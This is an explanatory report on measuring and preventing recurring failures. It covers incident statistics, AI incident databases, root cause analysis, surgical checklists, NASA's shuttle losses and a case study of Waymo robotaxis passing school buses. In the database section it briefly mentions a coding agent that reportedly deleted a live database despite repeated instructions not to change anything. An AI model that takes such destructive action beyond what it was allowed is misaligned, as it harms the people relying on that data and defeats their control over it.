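Better detection can hide a fall in failures. Suppose a service has 100 failures a year and records 30% of them, which gives 30 reports. It then halves its failures to 50 and installs a monitor that raises the recorded share to 80%, which gives 40 reports. Reports have risen by a third although failures have fallen by half, so a manager judged on the number of reports would have been better off without the monitor.

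If operators know both detection rates, they can estimate the number of failures by dividing each count of reports by its rate (30/0.3 = 100 and 40/0.8 = 50). They can estimate the rates by planting errors or checking random samples, but mistakes in the rates affect the result. If the new monitor really records 60% of failures instead of 80%, the 40 reports represent about 67 failures. Running the new monitor over the old records too is simpler, if those records still exist. It also helps to record whether a person or a monitor found each incident, because a change in either source could shift the total. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people, not monitors, reported 38.3% of incidents.

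A fix made after an unusually bad month will usually seem to work even if it does nothing. Suppose a failure happens four times a month on average, and managers order a fix whenever a month has eight or more. By chance alone, about one month in 20 will be that bad. The following month will again have about four, so a useless fix will usually appear to have halved the failures. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The agency should compare the months after a fix with a long earlier period, leaving out the bad month that prompted it.

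A growing service can have more incidents even as its incident rate falls. If the agency grows from 200,000 to 600,000 renewals and cuts its rate from 6 to 3 per 100,000, the number of living people recorded as dead will rise from 12 to 18. The service will be safer for each claimant, but six more people will lose their payments. The agency should publish both the count and the rate.

Mengesha and colleagues estimated both the number and the rate of failures in conversations where US users sought support from chatbots about suicide or self-harm. Between 2024 and 2025, these conversations rose from about 4 million to 12 million. The chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in about 2.4 million of them in 2024 and 4 million in 2025. The failure rate therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, even though the number of failures rose.

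However, the fall in the rate is not really a separate finding, because Mengesha and colleagues calculated the number of harmful conversations by multiplying all conversations by a share based on OpenAI's figures for its own models. OpenAI measured that share on challenging conversations, so the totals are probably too high. Other companies' chatbots may also have improved by more or less than OpenAI's. After allowing for rough uncertainty in the estimates, the group put the probability that use had grown while the rate fell at only 59%.

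### Fairer comparisons

A staged roll-out avoids several of these problems. The agency could repair the software in a randomly chosen half of its offices first, and in the rest a few months later. Both halves would be measured in the same season, by the same monitor and after the same bad month, so a difference between them would be better evidence that the repair worked.

Rare failures still take a long time to measure. If the repair had no effect, three incidents would all fall in the unrepaired half by chance one time in eight (0.5³), and six would do so one time in 64. At the old rate, six incidents would take about 100,000 renewals in the unrepaired half, or 20 months, and delaying a promising repair that long would be hard to justify. For serious failures, the agency should apply the repair to both halves and accept weaker evidence.

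It could then compare the failure with one that the repair doesn't affect. If false death records and misread payslips both fell by half after a repair to the death records alone, a shared cause, such as a quiet season or poorer reporting, is a more likely explanation than the repair.

A control chart helps managers avoid reacting to chance variation. It shows each month's count of incidents, a line at the average, and limits usually set three standard deviations above and below that line. For random incidents, the standard deviation is about the square root of the average. If the average is four a month, the standard deviation is two and the upper limit is ten. A month with eight incidents falls within the limits, so it is not by itself a reason to suspect a new fault. Eight months in a row below the average would be good evidence of improvement, because if the underlying rate had not changed,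 the probability of any particular eight months all falling below the average would be about 1 in 800. Managers should still investigate individual incidents, since a count within the limits can include a serious failure.

Monthly counts are less useful for very rare failures. At the old rate, 55% of months would have no false death records. The agency could instead plot the number of renewals between incidents. A gap would have to reach about 110,000 renewals, or 11 months, to be as unusual as a point outside the limits on an ordinary chart.

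### What public databases can and cannot show

Public incident databases don't record how much AI systems are used, so they can't supply incident rates. McGregor acknowledged in the AI Incident Database's first year that it was hard to show how the rate of incidents in policing, for example, was changing. The database grew from fewer than 100 incidents in November 2020 to just over 400 in December 2022, and Mengesha and colleagues put the total at 1,460 in 2026. More failures, more use of AI, more press interest and more volunteers could all have contributed to this growth.

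Abraham and colleagues checked the database against better records, the collision reports that California requires within ten days from companies testing autonomous vehicles. The database never had more than four autonomous vehicle incidents in a month, while the companies reported as many as 22 collisions. The two monthly series were only weakly correlated (r = 0.123), and allowing for late reports did not strengthen the correlation much. Some of the mismatch may be because the database also includes incidents outside California. Even so, the database was a poor way to track collisions in the state.

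They then used the mileage to calculate the number of incidents per million miles. Between December 2020 and November 2024, this rate fell while the number of incidents stayed flat. Abraham and colleagues attribute the flat count to growth in driving. The fall in the rate could easily be due to chance (p = 0.274). Even with good exposure data, a few dozen incidents may be too few to show a trend.

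Duplicates can distort the counts further. In the same study of chatbots, Mengesha and colleagues searched the OECD's incident monitor for US cases and found eight matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025. After they removed duplicates and general articles about the problem, one case remained for 2024 and three for 2025. The monitor automatically groups news stories about the same event, but only if they are within four days of each other, so later coverage can appear as a new incident.

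Careful editing solves this problem but not the lack of exposure. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) merged 602 candidate reports about AI agents into 487 records under written rules. In its main group of records, actual harm occurred in 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues warn that these figures reflect how the records reached them, not how risky the agents are. Almost all the records about approval came from researchers who had found or demonstrated a weakness, which rarely hurts anyone, while many of those about autonomous agents came from real attacks and failures, so the difference doesn't show that approvals prevent harm.

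Older reporting systems carry similar warnings. NASA says its voluntary aviation reports cannot show how often something happens, and guidance for drug companies advises against using voluntary reports to calculate how often a side effect occurs, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*.

Some researchers have tried to account for the missing exposure, meaning how much AI is used. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) compared an index of incidents with an index of AI use and found that use was rising substantially faster than incidents. This is some evidence that the rate of incidents per use is falling. However, the incident index mixes harm with near misses and lawsuits, and journalists may report a smaller share of failures as they become less newsworthy.

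Databases also miss some kinds of harm more than others. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children, warns that slow harms such as growing dependence on a chatbot rarely produce an event that anyone reports. The study records only one main failure per incident, so a contributing cause could recur many times without appearing in the totals.

Databases are much better at showing that a failure can happen. One well-documented repeat disproves a company's claim that it has eliminated a failure, though an absence of reports can't prove the claim. Databases also help people design tests. Kumar and colleagues compared their registry with a set of 1,054 security tests for AI agents, all of which involved an attacker. The registry had 92 failures with no attacker, such as a coding agent that reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions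 not to change anything.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) recommends getting failure rates from the audit data of the organisations that run the systems, because that data includes the cases in which nothing went wrong. New reporting laws may not make such data public. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported to the authorities but does not require the authorities to publish the reports. An agency could voluntarily publish the number of renewals each month beside the number of people it wrongly recorded as dead.

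## What stops a failure from happening again?

Counting recurrences can show that a repair failed, but someone still has to choose a better one. That choice comes late in a longer process, and a mistake at any stage can let the failure return.

### From the first report to a verified fix

The invented agency's software read a claimant's £310 wage as £3,100. When she phones to say that her payment has stopped, the caseworker records what happened, when, and which version of the software handled the case.

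The next stage, containment, limits the harm before anyone knows the cause. The agency restores her payment and temporarily holds every suspension that follows a large rise in wages. Staff also save the payslip image, the software's logs and the instructions that reviewers were following. Sidhu and colleagues stress that investigators need records of the organisation's decisions as well as technical data.

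The agency then searches the past year's renewals for other people affected. It finds 46 renewals in which wages rose about tenfold in a month. The software misread 38 of these, and staff correct those files too. They should also search for wages that fell to a tenth, because people who receive too much money seldom complain.

The causal analysis starts from the fact that all 38 payslips came from one payroll company, which had begun printing wages to a single decimal place. The software dropped the decimal point and read 310.0 as 3100. Engineers change the software and test it on the 38 payslips. They also test it on a few thousand that the old version read correctly, because a careless fix could make the software read a genuine £3,100 as £310.

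The last stage is verification, some time after the change. The Joint Commission's *Guidelines for development of strong corrective actions*, written for hospitals, require at least one measure for every action. A process measure confirms that the organisation carried out the action, and an outcome measure shows whether it worked. For the agency, the process measure could be the share of offices that run the new version. The outcome measure could be the number of misread wages in a random sample of payslips, judged with the statistical tests for rare events.

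ASHRM's *After Your Root Cause Analysis Tip Sheet* (2025), also written for hospitals, recommends a follow-up meeting within 60 days of the investigation's final meeting and audits to confirm that staff have kept to the plan for 12 to 18 months. The long audit matters because fixes can disappear, as HMRC's early payroll check did after the pilot.

Many corrective actions may never be carried out. *Experience feedback committees*, a study of committees that review incidents in hospital departments, examined 206 corrective actions. Nobody was in charge of 22% of them, and only 26% had a deadline.

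### Asking which control was missing

Hospitals usually investigate serious incidents with root cause analysis, which traces an event back to its underlying causes. One popular technique is to keep asking why. The claimant's payment stopped because her recorded wage was too high. The wage was too high because the software lost a decimal point, and that happened because a payroll company changed its layout. An investigator could stop there and blame the company, while a colleague who started by asking why nobody noticed a tenfold rise in wages could end up blaming the reviewers.

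Both chains of causes are accurate but incomplete, because each omits the other. Looking for a single root cause also encourages people to think that removing one cause will be enough. If the agency only updates the software to read the new layout, a coffee stain on next month's payslip could stop someone else's payment in the same way.

*Our first review* (Kwok, Mah and Pang, 2020) examined 214 investigations from public hospitals in Hong Kong. Asking "why" five times was one of the two most common techniques. Staff behaviour accounted for 46% of the 504 causes investigators listed. The most frequent cause, at 30%, was that someone had not followed a policy. In many reports, investigators called this a "violation" even when the person had forgotten a step, and did not explore why the step was easy to forget.

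In a systems analysis, which like STPA follows Leveson's theory, investigators ask which controls should have prevented the harm and why each was missing or ineffective. Nolan gives the example of a 2016 outage at Reddit. During maintenance, engineers switched off a program that adjusts the number of servers. A second program, which manages the site's settings, switched it back on, and the site went down. Both programs worked as designed, so a search for a broken part would have found nothing. Reddit lacked a control to keep the first program off until the maintenance was over.

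In the benefit agency, a systems analysis might produce this list:

| Control that could have prevented the harm | What investigators find |
|---|---|
| The supplier tests the software on new payslip layouts | The contract does not require it |
| A program holds wages that rise tenfold | Nobody built one |
| A reviewer compares the wage with the payslip | The screen shows only the software's figure |
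| The claimant can reply before the payment stops | The letter goes out on the day of the suspension |
| A manager tracks errors by payroll company | The monthly report gives only a total |

Any one of the first four could have saved this claimant's payment, whatever caused the misreading, and the fifth would have helped later claimants.

A better analysis does not guarantee better fixes. England's National Health Service has been replacing root cause analysis with systems-based investigations. *From Root Cause Analysis to Systems Thinking* (Challinor, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) compared seven reports of each kind from one mental health trust. The newer reports scored higher for their systems approach and for involving the people affected. Yet 89% of their recommendations were administrative, such as updating a policy or reminding staff of a standard, compared with 82% under the old method.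 The newer reports also contained about 19 recommendations each, up from eight, which gives managers more work and makes it easier to lose track of some recommendations.

Each group had only seven reports, so the difference between 82% and 89% means little. The newer reports also dealt only with homicides and non-accidental deaths, for which physical safeguards may be harder to devise. Still, there is no sign that the new method produced stronger fixes early on.

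### Ranking the fixes

Safety engineers rank corrective actions by how much they depend on people remembering to do the right thing. The ranking below runs from strongest to weakest.

| Type of action | In the benefit agency | How it could still fail |
|---|---|---|
| Make the failure impossible | Take wages from employers' electronic returns and stop reading payslips | The return may belong to someone else |
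| Limit it automatically | Block any suspension after a tenfold rise in wages until the employer confirms the figure | Smaller misreadings get through |
| Add a check | Have a caseworker compare each wage with the payslip | The caseworker is tired or rushed |
| Train staff | Run a course on payslip layouts | People forget, and new staff have missed it |
| Remind staff | Send an email asking for care | Most readers already thought they were being careful |

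Hospitals use a similar three-level ranking from the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In an example from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Action Hierarchy Tool*, a hospital where patients fall at the main entrance replaces its revolving doors with powered sliding or swinging ones, so preventing falls there doesn't depend on anyone remembering to do something. The tool recommends at least one strong or intermediate action after every investigation.

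Kwok and colleagues rate a checklist as a medium-strength action and a double check, in which a second person repeats the first person's work, as a weak one. An agency that adds another reviewer after every incident is therefore relying on one of the weaker remedies, and it gives the existing reviewers a reason to expect someone else to catch the error.

The ranking is sensible, but it is based only on the type of action. A strong action aimed at the wrong cause won't stop the failure from recurring. A strong action can also introduce new errors, as electronic returns could if they replaced misread payslips with mismatched records. Weak actions can also be necessary. The Joint Commission says that training is often needed to establish proficiency, though it is unlikely to be enough alone. If the agency introduces electronic returns, caseworkers will need training to read them.

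### What hospitals do after an investigation

Hospitals often choose weak actions. Of the 760 recommendations in the Hong Kong reports, Kwok and colleagues rated 2% strong, 15% medium and 82% weak. Training and education made up 61%. *Are root cause analyses recommendations effective and sustainable* applied similar criteria to 1,137 recommendations from the Australian state of Victoria and rated 8% strong, 44% medium and 48% weak.

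Lea, Lawton and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring the “Black Box” of Recommendation Generation*, reviewed 11 studies, including those two. Less than 7% of the recommendations they could place in the ranking were strong. Investigators had tools for finding the causes of an incident, but none of the studies described a specific method for turning those causes into recommendations, so investigators apparently had to improvise.

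The same events kept happening at one large US teaching hospital. Kellogg, Hettinger and colleagues (2017), in *Our current approach to root cause analysis*, examined its 302 investigations from 2001 to 2008. Only 106 proposed any solutions, most often training (20%), a change of process (19.6%) or reinforcing an existing policy (15.2%). Surgeons continued to leave objects such as sponges inside patients throughout the period, although the hospital investigated every case. After one case, the investigators concluded that the sponge-counting policy was effective as written and that human error was a factor. Their remedy was to re-emphasise the policy at staff meetings.

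Kellogg and colleagues think the weak solutions explain the repeats. They may well be right, but the hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, and they did not calculate whether the rate of lost sponges rose or fell, or compare the hospital with one that chose stronger actions. Lea and colleagues found that studies of investigations did not report recurrence comprehensively. The evidence that hospitals prefer weak actions is therefore much better than the evidence on how many repeats a stronger action would prevent.

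The preference is understandable, because an investigation team can arrange a training session within weeks, while new equipment needs money and approval from outside the team. Kwok and colleagues also attribute it to investigators' lack of training, too little expertise in how design affects human error, and the complexity of large improvements. In the benefit agency, a team leader can email 40 caseworkers this afternoon, but only the head of the service can renegotiate the software contract.

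### The surgical safety checklist

The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is the best-measured example of an added checkpoint. The surgical team pauses before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. At each pause, they check details such as the patient's identity, the site of the operation and the sponge count.

Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality in a Global Population*, tested a surgical checklist in eight hospitals in eight countries. They followed 3,733 patients before the hospitals introduced the checklist and 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients who died fell from 1.5% to 0.8%, and the share with complications fell from 11% to 7%.

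Those are very large effects for a checklist. The study had no comparison group, so other improvements could have contributed, and staff knew that researchers were watching. The researchers also tracked six safety steps, such as giving antibiotics on time. Teams completed all six for 34% of patients before the checklist was introduced and 57% afterward. That improvement is real but seems small compared with a near-halving of deaths. The checklist may also have helped by getting people to talk to one another, or the study may have overstated its effect.

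A much larger test came when hospitals across Ontario adopted checklists. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with the three months after at 101 hospitals, with more than 100,000 operations in each period. The 30-day death rate went from 0.71% to 0.65% and the complication rate from 3.86% to 3.82%, but neither change was statistically significant. The confidence interval for the odds of death ran from 20% lower to 3% higher, which is consistent with a modest benefit but not with one as large as in the eight hospitals.

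Supporters of the checklist objected that the Ontario study had measured the effect of requiring the checklist, not of using it. In his editorial *The Checklist Conundrum* (2014), the patient-safety researcher Lucian Leape argued that the most likely explanation for the result was that teams had not actually used it. Ontario's hospitals reported almost complete compliance, but staff can tick a box without stopping to listen. Leape also thought three months was too short for surgical teams to change how they work.

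Direct observation supports the doubt about ticked boxes, at least in Britain. For *Compliance and use of the World Health Organization checklist in UK operating theatres*, Pickering, Robertson and colleagues (2013) watched 294 operations. Teams attempted the pause before the incision in almost nine out of ten of these, but the final pause in fewer than one in ten.

If the checklist works only where teams are trained and committed, a government that orders every hospital to use it should expect results closer to Ontario's. Baseline risk probably matters too, since Ontario's patients were less than half as likely to die as those in the eight hospitals, which left less room for improvement.

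Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues (2015) ran a stronger test in *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes*. They randomised the order in which surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals began using the checklist. Complications fell from 19.9% to 11.5%. Deaths also fell overall, but that could have been due to chance. Abbott, Ahmad and colleagues (2018) pooled the available studies in *The surgical safety checklist and patient outcomes after surgery* and found that the odds of death were about 25% lower with a checklist. They cautioned that hospitals that use checklists routinely may simply provide better care in general.

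The checklist probably helps when teams use it properly. The benefit agency could introduce one for suspensions, but it should watch a sample of reviews to see whether staff open the payslip before ticking the box to confirm they have.

### Turning staff corrections into software updates

In customer service, a company can use staff's everyday corrections to retrain its software. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Agent-in-the-Loop*, describe a pilot at the travel company Airbnb, in which the "agents" are human support workers. For each customer message, the software finds relevant documents and drafts two replies. The worker then does four things:

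- chooses the better reply;
- says whether they would use it, and why;
- marks which of the documents are relevant;
- adds any information the software should have had.

A language model and human reviewers check these labels against what the worker told the customer. If a worker calls the cancellation policy irrelevant and then quotes it to the customer, the label is probably wrong. The company then uses the filtered labels to retrain the models that find documents, rank them and write replies. Each update took weeks with this method, compared with three months when people labelled old conversations in spreadsheets.

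Forty workers each labelled about 11 cases a day, for a total of more than 5,000. The researchers compared the original models with versions retrained on each kind of label.

| Measure | Original | Retrained on old-style labels | Retrained on live labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant documents found among the top 75 | 63.4% | 67.0% | 70.8% |
| Share of the top eight documents that were relevant | 35.7% | 39.4% | 41.0% |
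| Correctness of replies | 85.1% | 86.8% | 88.2% |

The old-style labels account for at least about half of each gain, so the main advantage of the live labels may be speed. The test cases also came from the live system, which could favour models trained on its data.

Two of the smaller findings matter for recurrence. Models retrained on a mixture of old and new labels ranked documents better than models retrained on new labels alone. The difference was larger for older cases but also appeared in recent ones. A company that trains only on its latest corrections may therefore bring back errors it has already fixed. When the researchers trained a model on the replies that workers preferred, its helpfulness score rose but its citations became less accurate. Training only on preferred replies that workers had also adopted solved the citation problem.

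Zhao and colleagues did not measure whether corrected errors came back. The software's average performance can improve while it keeps giving the same wrong answer about one kind of refund. A company could check for repeated errors by saving every corrected conversation and rerunning them all before each update. Retraining makes an error less likely but not impossible, so a costly error also needs a fixed limit, such as a program that refuses refunds above the amount paid.

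### Learning from other organisations' failures

The agency could avoid some failures by learning about them from others first, which is the purpose of the AI Incident Database. McGregor modeled it on aviation, where investigators publish their findings in shared databases. Aviation deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970, though better aircraft and training also contributed.

McGregor imagined a risk officer at a social network that plans to translate posts automatically searching the database and finding the case of a man who was arrested after software translated his "good morning" as "attack them". Similarly, an engineer working on a self-driving car could find the case of a woman who was shamed for jaywalking after a Chinese system mistook her picture on the side of a bus for her, and add pictures of people to the car's safety tests.

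Six years later, Sidhu and colleagues concluded that collecting information about incidents does not produce learning or reduce risk unless someone analyses what happened and changes how an organisation works. They also noted that AI has no widely adopted system for recording near misses, which other high-risk industries collect routinely.

In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) accept that the database has fallen short of its original mission. Aviation has specialist investigators, but the news reports in the database rarely explain a failure well enough for a developer to avoid repeating it. The editors have tried to fill this gap by recording public responses from the companies involved, but only 5.8% of new incidents have one. Richards and colleagues argue that the database is more useful for studying who accepts responsibility after a failure.

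They also cite an exception that supports McGregor's original idea. After the fatal Uber crash in 2018, a researcher could identify 24 sources of risk, including organisational ones, because official investigators had published detailed reports. This suggests that the problem is a lack of investigations, not the idea of sharing them. The benefit agency could help by publishing a page on the lost decimal point and the payslip layout that caused it, so that other users of the same software could test for it the same day.

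### Why one organisation repeated its disaster

Some organisations investigate a failure thoroughly, make many changes and still repeat it. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair* (2024), the sociologist Diane Vaughan compares NASA, which lost two space shuttles, with the US air traffic control system. Both were short of money and under pressure to keep to a schedule.

The shuttle Challenger broke apart in 1986 after rubber seals called O-rings failed in one of its booster rockets. Engineers had first seen unexpected damage to the seals in 1981. They analysed it and judged the risk acceptable, partly because each joint had a backup seal. As more damage appeared on later flights, they accepted that too. Vaughan calls this normalising the deviation, and emphasises that each decision looked reasonable and followed the rules at the time.

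The day before the launch, engineers at the company that made the boosters recommended delaying it because of the cold. Thirty-four people at three sites discussed the recommendation by telephone. NASA managers challenged the engineers' data, which contained inconsistencies. Four managers at the company then overruled the engineers in a private discussion. When a NASA manager asked whether anyone had more to add, nobody spoke. The engineers didn't know that people at the other sites agreed with them and were preparing to cancel the launch.

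After the Challenger disaster, NASA made many safety changes to its procedures and equipment. In 2003 it lost another shuttle, Columbia, after a piece of insulating foam struck the wing during launch. Foam had hit earlier shuttles, and NASA had come to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. Managers turned down engineers' requests for satellite photographs of the wing. The official investigation concluded that NASA had not fixed the causes of the Challenger disaster, and that engineers still had too little power to stop a flight.

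Air traffic controllers had more influence over their work. They have a union, and in the 1990s the government gave them a formal say in the design of new technology. In 2004 controllers in the Boston area began moving into a new shared control room so large that they could no longer hear one another. Supervisors sat inside a ring of desks with only three exits and could not reach the controllers quickly. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers had the ring split into two smaller ones with four exits each. The group also reorganised the airspace and the pay scales, which had caused resentment between the merged teams.

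Vaughan's comparison makes a good case that people who do the work should be able to change it, but comparing two organisations can't isolate one cause. The shuttle was experimental, while controllers direct standard aircraft all day and soon learn when something isn't working. Air traffic control has also had a disaster since then. In January 2025 an airliner and an army helicopter collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The US National Transportation Safety Board found records of more than 15,000 earlier occasions when aeroplanes and helicopters had come close to each other there. This looks a lot like the damaged seals, and it suggests that an organisation can repair one part of its work well while getting used to danger in another.

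Everyone at the benefit agency has got used to a warning sign, the 200 misread payslips a month. A caseworker who corrects several of them every day may recognise the new layout long before a manager sees its effect in the totals. She can prevent the next suspension only if whoever controls the software must act on her report or explain why not.

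## Did a software fix stop robotaxis from passing school buses?

In the 2025–26 school year, the school district in Austin, Texas, was in much the same position as that caseworker. Its cameras kept recording Waymo's driverless taxis illegally passing its school buses, but only Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, could change their software. Waymo updated the software in November 2025. More of the taxis passed buses that winter, and a year later a federal regulator was still trying to find out whether the update had worked.

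### From one video to a recall

Every US state forbids drivers to pass a school bus that has its stop arm (a folding stop sign) extended. On 22 September 2025, a driverless Waymo in Atlanta stopped for one, then drove around the front of the bus and down its other side while children were getting off. A video of this led the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety and recalls, to open an inquiry on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), Waymo's roughly 2,000 cars drove about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought similar earlier incidents were likely at that mileage.

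The Atlanta case prompted Austin's school police to review their own footage. None of the district's bus drivers had reported a Waymo, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, but the buses' cameras had been recording violations since August. The district wrote to Waymo on 29 October, and Waymo replied on 5 November that it had made "certain software updates".

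On 20 November the district wrote again. In Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), its lawyers counted 19 cases, about 1.5 a week. Five had happened since Waymo's letter. In one of them, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road.

Those five cases don't show that the update failed, because the cars involved may not have had it yet. Waymo installed it gradually between 5 and 17 November, and the last of the 19 cases was on 14 November. The district still took the five cases as proof that the update wasn't working.

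The 1 December case is harder to explain away. The district's police chief, quoted in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars illegally moving past school*, said the bus had been standing with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute when the Waymo passed it. Waymo's safety board decided on a recall the next day, and the company filed it on 10 December for 3,067 vehicles. All of them already had the update, so the recall did not change how they drove.

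More violations on 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January brought the total to 24, according to Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*.

### What the update repaired

Waymo describes the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software is designed to keep its cars out of the way of buses and other priority vehicles. A new version, which reached most of the cars in mid-September, changed how the software predicts what other road users will do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and drove it on to clear the way. The November update gave priority to staying stopped.

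This is a strong type of corrective action, but it targeted one cause, and there were probably others. Waymo linked 12 citations to the fault. Even if all 12 came from Austin, seven of the district's 19 cases remain unexplained. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools have counted violations by Waymo cars since May 2025, months before the software version that Waymo blames. Going back to the older software would therefore probably not have ended the problem.

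The fault also affected only cars that had stopped or were stopping, but NewsNation's *Waymo vehicles illegally pass school buses 19 times this year, videos show* describes some videos of cars that didn't stop for the bus at all. Waymo may have suspected that its cars were failing to recognise the buses' signals. In early December it spent four hours testing two cars around seven buses from different manufacturers in a district parking lot, according to School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*. Waymo said it was collecting data on different light patterns.

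### A wrong answer from remote assistance

A driverless Waymo car can request remote assistance, which is information or advice from a person elsewhere, when its software is uncertain how to proceed. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends changes, gives preliminary facts about one such request in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

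At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin was picking up students, with its lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop. Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" Another car passed the bus, and then an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The Waymo drove past the bus with the stop arms still extended, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus, five with human drivers, and nobody crashed.

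The Texas Tribune (2026) reported that the agent told the car it could pass. In the NTSB's account, the agent only answered "No" to a question about the bus, and the car then drove on. The agent may or may not have known that the answer would have that effect. The NTSB has not yet determined a probable cause or published what the agent could see, how long the agent had to answer, or why the answer was wrong. It also mentions a 14 January case involving a bus on a special-needs route, but does not say whether that car requested remote assistance.

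The 12 January case therefore repeated the harm that the recall was meant to prevent, but the cause was different from the one Waymo had described. This car stopped and waited until a person gave it a wrong answer. NHTSA had already seen that remote assistance might matter. On 3 December, in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), it asked Waymo to explain the role of remote staff around school buses and the criteria for letting a car proceed.

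A wrong "No" is more dangerous than a wrong "Yes" because it sends a car past children instead of making it wait briefly. Waymo could reasonably require a second person to agree before a car moves, or have the car wait until its own cameras show the stop arm folding in. Either rule would delay some cars unnecessarily, but school buses rarely stop for long.

Remote staff also have other duties. After a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026, an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, according to the NTSB. Some remote staff work overseas, and Senator Ed Markey, quoted in Futurism's *It Turns Out That When Waymos Are Stumped, They Get Intervention*, fears that hostile actors could take over an overseas site. The error in Austin is a separate matter, since the agent who made it was in Michigan.

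### Who could have caught it

Seven checkpoints had a chance to catch the problem.

| Checkpoint | What it could inspect | What it could change | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| The car's software | The bus, its lights and its stop arm | Whether the car stops and stays stopped | Some cars stopped and then drove on; others did not stop |
| Remote assistance | The car's question, and whatever else the agent could see | The car's next move | An agent gave a wrong answer on 12 January |
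| Bus cameras | Vehicles passing any of the district's 519 buses | Nothing at the time | They recorded violations that no bus driver reported |
| The school district | Footage that a contractor had already filtered | Send fines and complain to Waymo | It found the pattern in October, but could not make Waymo stop |
| Waymo's safety staff | Data from the whole fleet | The software, and where and when cars run | They found one cause in October and updated every car by 17 November |
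| NHTSA | Incident reports and Waymo's answers | Press for a recall or a better remedy | It opened an inquiry in 2025 and a second one in 2026 |
| NTSB | Detailed evidence about single incidents | Recommend changes | It is still investigating |

Only the first two could have stopped a car before it passed a bus. The other five could only prevent the next violation, so their speed mattered. On 22 September, Waymo's monitoring picked up the first case it later linked to the fault, and the last car received the update eight weeks after that. The district's cameras had recorded violations before then, but its police mailed each ticket to the car's owner as they would for any driver. Nobody at the district seems to have noticed how many tickets one owner was getting until the Atlanta video appeared.

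### Should Waymo have stopped at school hours?

In its letter of 20 November, the district demanded that Waymo keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. The district did not want students exposed to the cars while Waymo worked on a fix. Four days later, Topka (2025) asked Waymo on NHTSA's behalf, in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, whether it had complied with the demand or planned to.

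Waymo declined. Koopman's *The Waymo School Bus Problem* quotes the district's police chief as saying that the company disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers in these situations. The district had no obvious way to make Waymo comply outside the courts, because Texas has barred cities from regulating autonomous vehicles since 2017.

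Human drivers are a low standard for comparison, since Austin's school buses record a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year. Waymo's cars made only 24 of these, but they are also a small share of the city's traffic. Comparing their rate with that of human drivers requires knowing how many stopped buses each group met.

Travis Pickford, the district's assistant police chief, said that about 98% of people ticketed in the first semester did not get a second ticket, while Waymo kept getting them. The comparison is unfair to Waymo in one respect, because a single driver meets far fewer buses than a whole fleet. But Pickford is right that a fine can teach a person to be more careful, while a Waymo drives the same way until an engineer changes something.

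The halt would have covered more than eight hours a day, including both rush hours. It might not have made students safer, because some passengers would have switched to cars with human drivers, who also pass stopped school buses. A narrower restriction would have been easier to justify. Waymo had decided on the update by 30 October but did not finish installing it on all its cars until 17 November. It could have kept cars without the update off the road during school hours, which might have prevented some of the five November cases. After 1 December, it could have continued testing during those hours with a trained driver in each car to brake if needed.

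### Has the failure stopped?

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall's remedy worked. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA says that most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, and it wants to find out why. It has not concluded that the update failed, and it still listed the query as open on 19 November 2026.

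Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had "received no citations since March", as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026). Both statements could be true, because an incident leads to a citation only if a camera or a police officer catches it.

NHTSA must know of incidents that are not public. Austin has seven dated cases after the update, compared with 19 before it: the five from 1 December to 12 January, the one on 14 January, and one on 25 March that Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* reported. If NHTSA's count includes all 19, at least 20 incidents must have followed the update to make up a majority. Some may come from Atlanta, where schools had recorded nine violations by January, and others from Waymo's own monitoring. Bot Mutiny reports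 that the total is confidential.

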